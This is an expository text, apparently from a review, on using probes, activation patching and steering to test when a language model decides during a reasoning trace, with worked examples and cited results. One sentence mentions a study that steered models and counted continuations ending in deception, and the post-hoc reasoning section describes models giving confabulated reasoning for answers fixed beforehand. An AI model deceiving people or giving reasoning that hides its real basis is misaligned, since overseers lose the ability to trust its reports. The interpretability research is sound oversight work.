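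If a pooled readout stays high while a single-token readout dips, the information has only moved out of the latest state.

The model may also change how it represents the decision. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and the decision affects the first until token 500 and the second after that. A probe trained at the end of the trace has weights (0, 1), so its reading stays at 0.5 for 500 tokens and then jumps. The jump shows when the representation changed, not when the model decided. To check for this, researchers can train a probe at each position and test it at every other one. A probe that works at token 100 but fails at token 900 suggests the representation has changed.

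A difference between early and late probes only suggests that the model represents the decision differently, because a probe's weights also depend on the noise. Let s be the decision and n be noise unrelated to it. If early states are (s + n, n), the best weights are (1, −1), which cancel n and leave s. If later states are (s + n, −n), the best weights are (1, 1). The two weight vectors are at right angles and the first probe works badly on the later states, even though the decision affects only the first number at both times. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore built their directions from average hidden states instead of probe weights. In the example, the difference between the averages for the two outcomes points along (1, 0) at both times.

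Nwadike and colleagues compared probe weights with directions based on averages in their small arithmetic model, using the average cosine similarity between positions. The directions based on averages were more stable along the trace in every part of the network. The comparison is easy to repeat in larger models.

A linear probe can also miss information that is present in a nonlinear form. For example, a request might ask for either music or weather, and the only available tool might provide one or the other. The model should call the tool when the two match. If the hidden state stores the request and the tool as two separate numbers, no linear threshold can classify all four combinations correctly. A logistic regression trained on equal numbers of each outputs 0.5 for all of them. Once the network stores whether the two match as a single number, the probe's output jumps. In this case the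 jump may well show correctly when the model decided, since the network had already stored the request and the tool but hadn't yet combined them.

Once the researcher has ruled out the errors above, a successful reading shows that the information was available by that token, though it may have arrived earlier. A failed reading at an earlier token doesn't show that the information was absent at that point.

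### How much of the work the probe does itself

A more flexible probe could read the match in the last example from the start, but the probe itself would be comparing the request with the tool. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this problem for probes of grammar in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They argue that if a representation preserves all the information in the text, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

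More powerful probes can give earlier dates for a model's decision. At temperature zero, an unlimited probe could always predict the outcome at the last token of the prompt, if necessary by solving the problem itself. When a probe curve starts to rise therefore depends on the probe as well as the model.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. They took part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 tags, and gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept in all contexts. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are their results for ELMo, a language model from 2018:

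| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network could have got much of its accuracy by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy on random tags to 80.6% and hardly changed its accuracy on the real task. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents selectivity as a baseline check for probes.

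Comparing parts of a network by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. Word identity may be easier to read from the first layer. Positions in a trace could differ in the same way, with prompts easier to recognise at some tokens than at others.

Belinkov (2021) points out in the review *Probing Classifiers* that control tasks suit properties of single words and are harder to extend to whole sentences. A control task for reasoning traces could assign each prompt a random outcome that all its traces share. If a probe trained on some traces predicts the random outcomes of other traces from the same prompts, it can recognise individual prompts. When the test prompts are new, the probe always scores at chance on this control, and only comparing traces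 from the same prompt can rule out that it recognises broader types of prompt.

Other researchers disagreed about how to handle powerful probes. Belinkov describes an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. Voita and Titov instead measured how short a code could transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, which penalises both errors and complexity. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers should report accuracy and complexity together, because it is easy to choose a probe that scores well on either one alone. For timing, this would mean reporting the onset for probes of varying complexity. An onset that moves from token 600 to token 50 with a slightly larger probe is poor evidence about the model.

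*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control task because accuracy on random tags needn't come from the probe alone. The representation may also make the tags easier to learn. The paper's own method got 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's layer results support the objection, since the same linear probe scored 71.2 on random tags with ELMo's first layer and about 65 with its second.

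The training target matters as much as the probe's size. Subhnil and colleagues compared wrong traces that had become unrecoverable partway through with wrong traces that could still have been saved at every point tested. A probe trained on final correctness gave the unrecoverable trace the higher score in 76% of pairs. A second probe, trained on resampled success rates and reading the same layers of Qwen3-8B, did so in only 40%. The probes also differed in design, so the training targets may not fully explain the gap, but neither ranking can be called the model's own assessment.

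### Information that the model doesn't use

Even a simple probe with good controls may find information that plays no part in the decision. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe could still identify the tense of new sentences from one network trained on this data with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing.

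Much of this information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When training started from random vectors, accuracy for the same type of network fell to about 60%. In an artificial task, networks encoded a property even when it appeared in the data as random noise. A large language model has learned from far more text than these networks, so its hidden states probably encode many properties that don't matter to the choice at hand.

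*Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed properties from a language model's representations and measured how its predictions changed. It found that how well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to whether the model used it. If a probe for tool calls detects only that a request needs a tool, its readings will rise early whether the model uses that information immediately, hundreds of tokens later or never.

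## Testing whether the early signal drives the behaviour

In the song example, a probe may be able to read "no tool fits" from the hidden state before the reasoning begins, even if Qwen3-4B does not use that information and decides only in its sixth sentence. To find out whether an early signal helps cause the behaviour, researchers have to alter the signal and see whether the behaviour changes.

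Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, found a clear case of a readable signal that the model doesn't use. They asked models to count identical items. In six open-weight models, a linear readout recovered the count from the last token of the prompt, but shifting the hidden state along that readout's direction almost never changed the answer. Replacing the whole final-layer state with one from another prompt transferred the first token of that prompt's answer. This happened even when the researchers reset the readable count to its old value, so the hidden state contained the answer outside the part that the probe read.

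### Adding a direction or exchanging states

Steering adds a vector v, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the hidden state. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered tool calls, using the difference between the average states of the two outcomes as v. Some researchers use the probe's weights instead.

Probe weights are often a poor choice for the steering direction v. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that probes use predictive information along directions that have little effect on later layers. Restricting the probes to directions with a large effect improved steering by a median of 118% in Gemma and 17% in Llama, and the probes still detected their concepts about as well. Failing to steer a model with probe weights is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the information.

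The other method, activation patching, exchanges hidden states between two runs:

1. Run the model on a donor text and save its hidden states at certain layers and tokens.
2. Run it on a recipient text and overwrite the hidden states at the same places with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers and later tokens compute as usual.
4. Check whether the behaviour moves towards the donor's.

Exchanging states between two runs doesn't require a direction, and the copied states are ones the model actually produces. But the exchange carries over everything in those states, so the two runs should differ only in what the researcher wants to test. An exchange can also fail even when the state matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists reasons for this, including a donor state that doesn't fit the recipient's context and several circuits that do the same job.

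### What a test of timing requires

Neither method can show when the model made a decision if the researcher applies it throughout the trace. The researcher has to intervene in one short window at a time, at different points in the trace, and plot the effect against position.

The text in and before the window also has to stay the same. If steering at token 50 changes the word at token 51, every later token is computed from different text, and the experiment tests the effect of wording, as it would if we changed the opening sentence of a trace about a borderline request. Exchanging activations has a similar problem when the words in the window differ. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports high success rates for patching in the early layers of gpt-oss-20b and notes that patching there is much like replacing the words.

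If the prompt and the text are both identical, the hidden states are too, so swapping them would change nothing. The two runs therefore have to differ somewhere before the window. In the song example, one prompt could offer set_volume and the other play_song. The researcher would put the same opening sentences of reasoning after both prompts, then copy the hidden states of one sentence from the play_song run into the set_volume run. Continuing that run 100 times would show whether tool calls become more common. The researcher would then do the same for the next sentence.

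Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, ran a similar test on DeepSeek V3. They asked it for sums, such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, and put 50 dots between the question and the answer. The dots are the same in every run, but the model uses them to work on the sum. They paired questions that shared one number and differed in the other, then took the information that the dots make available to later tokens in one run, the donor, and transplanted it into the other. This moved the donor's answer up 70 places in the ranking of possible next tokens, from 88th to 18th. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the differing number was often readable moved it up 65 places, while transplanting the other 41 moved it up 12.

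In this case the readable positions were also the ones that affected the output, but the transplant seldom determined it. In a simpler task with 100 dots, the model gave the donor's answer 13% of the time.

A written chain of thought makes such tests harder because the model can recover from a change to its hidden states by rereading its text. Dai and Fan replaced the hidden states of the last few items in a list with those from a donor run and left the text in place. When gpt-oss-20b continued counting, it started from the donor's count in 10 of 13 cases. In gemma-4-26b, on a task about objects swapping places, the same kind of replacement moved immediate answers towards the donor's. When the model could reason first, it reread the history of swaps and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases.

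It therefore helps to measure both the answer the model gives when forced to answer right after the window and the answers it reaches when it continues freely. If only the forced answer changes, the window held the model's current answer, but the model could rebuild the original one as it continued. Merrill and Srivastava likewise combined exchanges on fixed text with steering during generation, and they judged the steering by how many continuations ended in deception.

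Every window needs its own control. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) steers only the tokens of a single reasoning step and compares the result with that of a random vector of equal size, because any large enough push can disrupt a model. A random vector is a lenient control, since many random directions have little effect. Exchanging states with a donor that has the same outcome is a stricter control, and Dai and Fan found that such exchanges changed nothing.

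Intervening in a late window also leaves less text for the intervention to change. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), some answers given without reasoning ended after about three tokens, so a later intervention could not affect them.

### Steering answers that were readable before the reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tests whether an answer that a probe can read before the reasoning also influences the outcome. It covers instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion). Each model answered yes-or-no questions on four tasks, with 500 per task for training the probe and 500 for testing it. The probe direction was the difference between the average states for "yes" and "no" at the last token before the reasoning.

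| Task | Probe AUROC | Average accuracy gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 1.2 points |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Judging sports statements | 0.808 to 0.961 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 9.7 points |

Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67.2% of the anachronism questions right after reasoning, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.988. A probe that detected only the correct answer couldn't have scored that high, so this one must have predicted many of the model's mistakes too.

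The researchers note that early answers are less readable on tasks where reasoning helps more, but this pattern doesn't hold across models on logical deduction. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning on that task, the most of any model, and also had the highest AUROC. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest AUROC.

Changing the reasoning could also change an answer that the probe had predicted. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, 52% to 78% of answers on the anachronism task changed, although the probe had predicted the original answers almost perfectly.

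In the steering test, the researchers used questions the model had answered correctly and added the probe direction to every token it generated. The control was a random vector of the same size, at right angles to the probe direction. The probe direction flipped more answers than the control in every combination, and the gap was widest for the two largest models. At high strengths, the control flipped about half the answers, as one would expect if the model were guessing. Many outputs also became unreadable at those strengths, which cut most of the tests short.

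GPT-5-mini then sorted the reasoning behind the flipped answers into three kinds:

- **Confabulation:** the model states something false that supports the new answer. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.
- **Non-entailment:** the stated facts are true, but the answer doesn't follow from them. One model noted that limes are the cheapest fruit, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.
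- **Hallucination:** the reasoning contains false statements and the answer doesn't follow from them either.

The researchers argue that confabulation requires intact reasoning, so the flips don't come from a general breakdown. That is true of some flips, but in a random sample of 200 classified traces, the judge labelled 108 as hallucinations, 47 as confabulations, 40 as non-entailment and five as sound. Hallucinations also became more common as the push got stronger, which suggests that a breakdown explains a good part of the effect.

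They also take non-entailment as a sign that the answer bypasses the written reasoning. But the vector was still active when the model wrote its answer, so it could have influenced the answer word directly, as they acknowledge. Stopping the steering before the answer would test this. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) did so when steering models with emotions such as fear, and the effect on their choices stayed broadly similar in several tasks, so steering can evidently work through the reasoning alone, at least for emotions.

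The experiment's main limitation on the question of timing is that the intervention began only after the token the probe had read, so the early state was unchanged in every steered run. The experiment shows that the direction can influence the answer during generation, but not that the early state normally does so.

The results differed for GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model in the study. Its early AUROC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect on every task. The researchers suggest that this model relies more on its written reasoning. The steering method may also be unsuitable for this model, since Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering tests because they thought its mixture-of-experts design needed a different technique.

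### Correctness directions in ChainSearch

Nwadike and colleagues found a signal that a probe could read but that was of little use for steering. Their small model solved 71% of the test problems in ChainSearch, the arithmetic puzzle with BACK moves. A probe predicted whether the final expression would be correct, and its AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end of the trace.

They built steering vectors from probe weights and from differences between averages. They also trained a third kind of vector directly, by adjusting it until the correct expression became more likely at the end of an existing trace. These were some of the results from steering attention heads, the parallel units of the attention update, on 256 test problems:

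| Vector | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 5 | 4 |
| Trained directly | 5 | 3 |
| Probe weights, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

Other layers, positions and strengths did no better, and reversing the vector didn't reliably reverse its effect. Steering before every calculation changed more outcomes than steering once, but mostly for the worse. The vectors did change the length of the model's traces and how often it used BACK.

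The tests could have missed a small benefit. If ten answers changed, nine would have to be corrections and only one a new error for the result to be statistically significant. That is a net gain of about 3 percentage points on 256 problems. The researchers also compared steering strengths on only 16 problems per setting, so they may not have found the best strengths.

Even a firm negative result would be weak evidence about decisions such as whether to call a tool. In those decisions, pushing the model towards "yes" specifies an answer, whereas pushing it towards "correct" doesn't specify which numbers to multiply. The model might use its correctness signal only to decide when to go back, in which case strengthening the signal could stop it from leaving a dead end. A more direct test would be to push the signal towards "dead end" and check whether the model uses BACK more often. Nwadike and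 colleagues measured the use of BACK, but it changed in different ways depending on the vector and position.

### What each pattern of results would show

| Result | Most direct reading | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An early intervention changes the outcome and its control doesn't | The model uses something in the early states | The intervention created a new decision |
| Only late interventions work | The model decides late | The model rebuilds an early decision from the prompt |
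| Only early interventions work | The model has already acted on the signal | The text now contains the answer |
| Every window works equally well | The decision stays open | The vector pushes the output directly |
| No window works | The signal is a by-product | The decision has copies elsewhere, or the method is at fault |
| Random vectors work as well | The push disrupts the model | The outcome was nearly even, so any push could flip it |

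Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried 29 ways of steering Llama-3.1-8B away from a decodable kind of error on medical questions, and none improved accuracy. The same code successfully steered refusals, which makes a programming fault unlikely and the negative result more convincing.

Redundant copies are harder to exclude. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tested Ouro, a language model that runs its layers in several loops, on arithmetic problems where the intermediate sum a + b was readable from the hidden states. Replacing the part of the state that held the final answer with the same part from a donor problem changed the output digit to the donor's in 90% of pairs, while replacing the part that held a + b did so in 0.3%. But the model had already computed the answer by then, and the answer could have overridden the changed sum. Replacing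 a + b after removing the answer also had no effect, but the removal alone changed the digit in about 68% of pairs, which makes that test hard to interpret.

Positive results from steering have the opposite weakness, because a strong push can create a decision that the model would not otherwise have made. When v is the full difference between two averages, a strength of 1 moves the average "no" state to the average "yes" state. The study of yes-or-no answers used strengths from 2 to 20, and the tool-call study used 4 to 30.

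Suppose the average no-call and call states score −0.5 and 0.5 along v, and a later layer triggers a tool call whenever the score passes 3. Natural scores never exceed 2, so this trigger plays no part in ordinary traces. Steering the average no-call state with a strength of 4 raises its score to 3.5 and produces a call. The vector caused the call, but through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Testing strengths of 1 or less would avoid this error.

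Even a small push can give a misleading result. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) showed that this can happen when researchers exchange only the part of a state along a chosen direction. Suppose a state has two numbers. The first differs between outcomes but affects nothing later, while the second is always 0 but would change the behaviour if it weren't. The donor's state is (1, 0) and the recipient's is (0, 0). Exchanging only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1) gives the recipient (0.5, 0.5), and the behaviour changes because the second number is no longer 0. Exchanging the whole state gives the recipient (1, 0), and the behaviour stays the same.

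The edit in this example is smaller than the natural difference between the two states, so limiting the size of an edit can't rule out the problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes the same point about directions learned by training. Repeating the test with whole states can expose the problem.

Removing a signal from traces that already have it is another way to avoid creating a decision, provided that the intervention only removes the signal. Li and colleagues removed the answer's direction at strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the strength that changed the answer's probability most. If the strength multiplies the amount removed, only a strength of 1 just removes the signal. A strength of 10 leaves nine times the original amount with the opposite sign, which pushes strongly towards a different answer.
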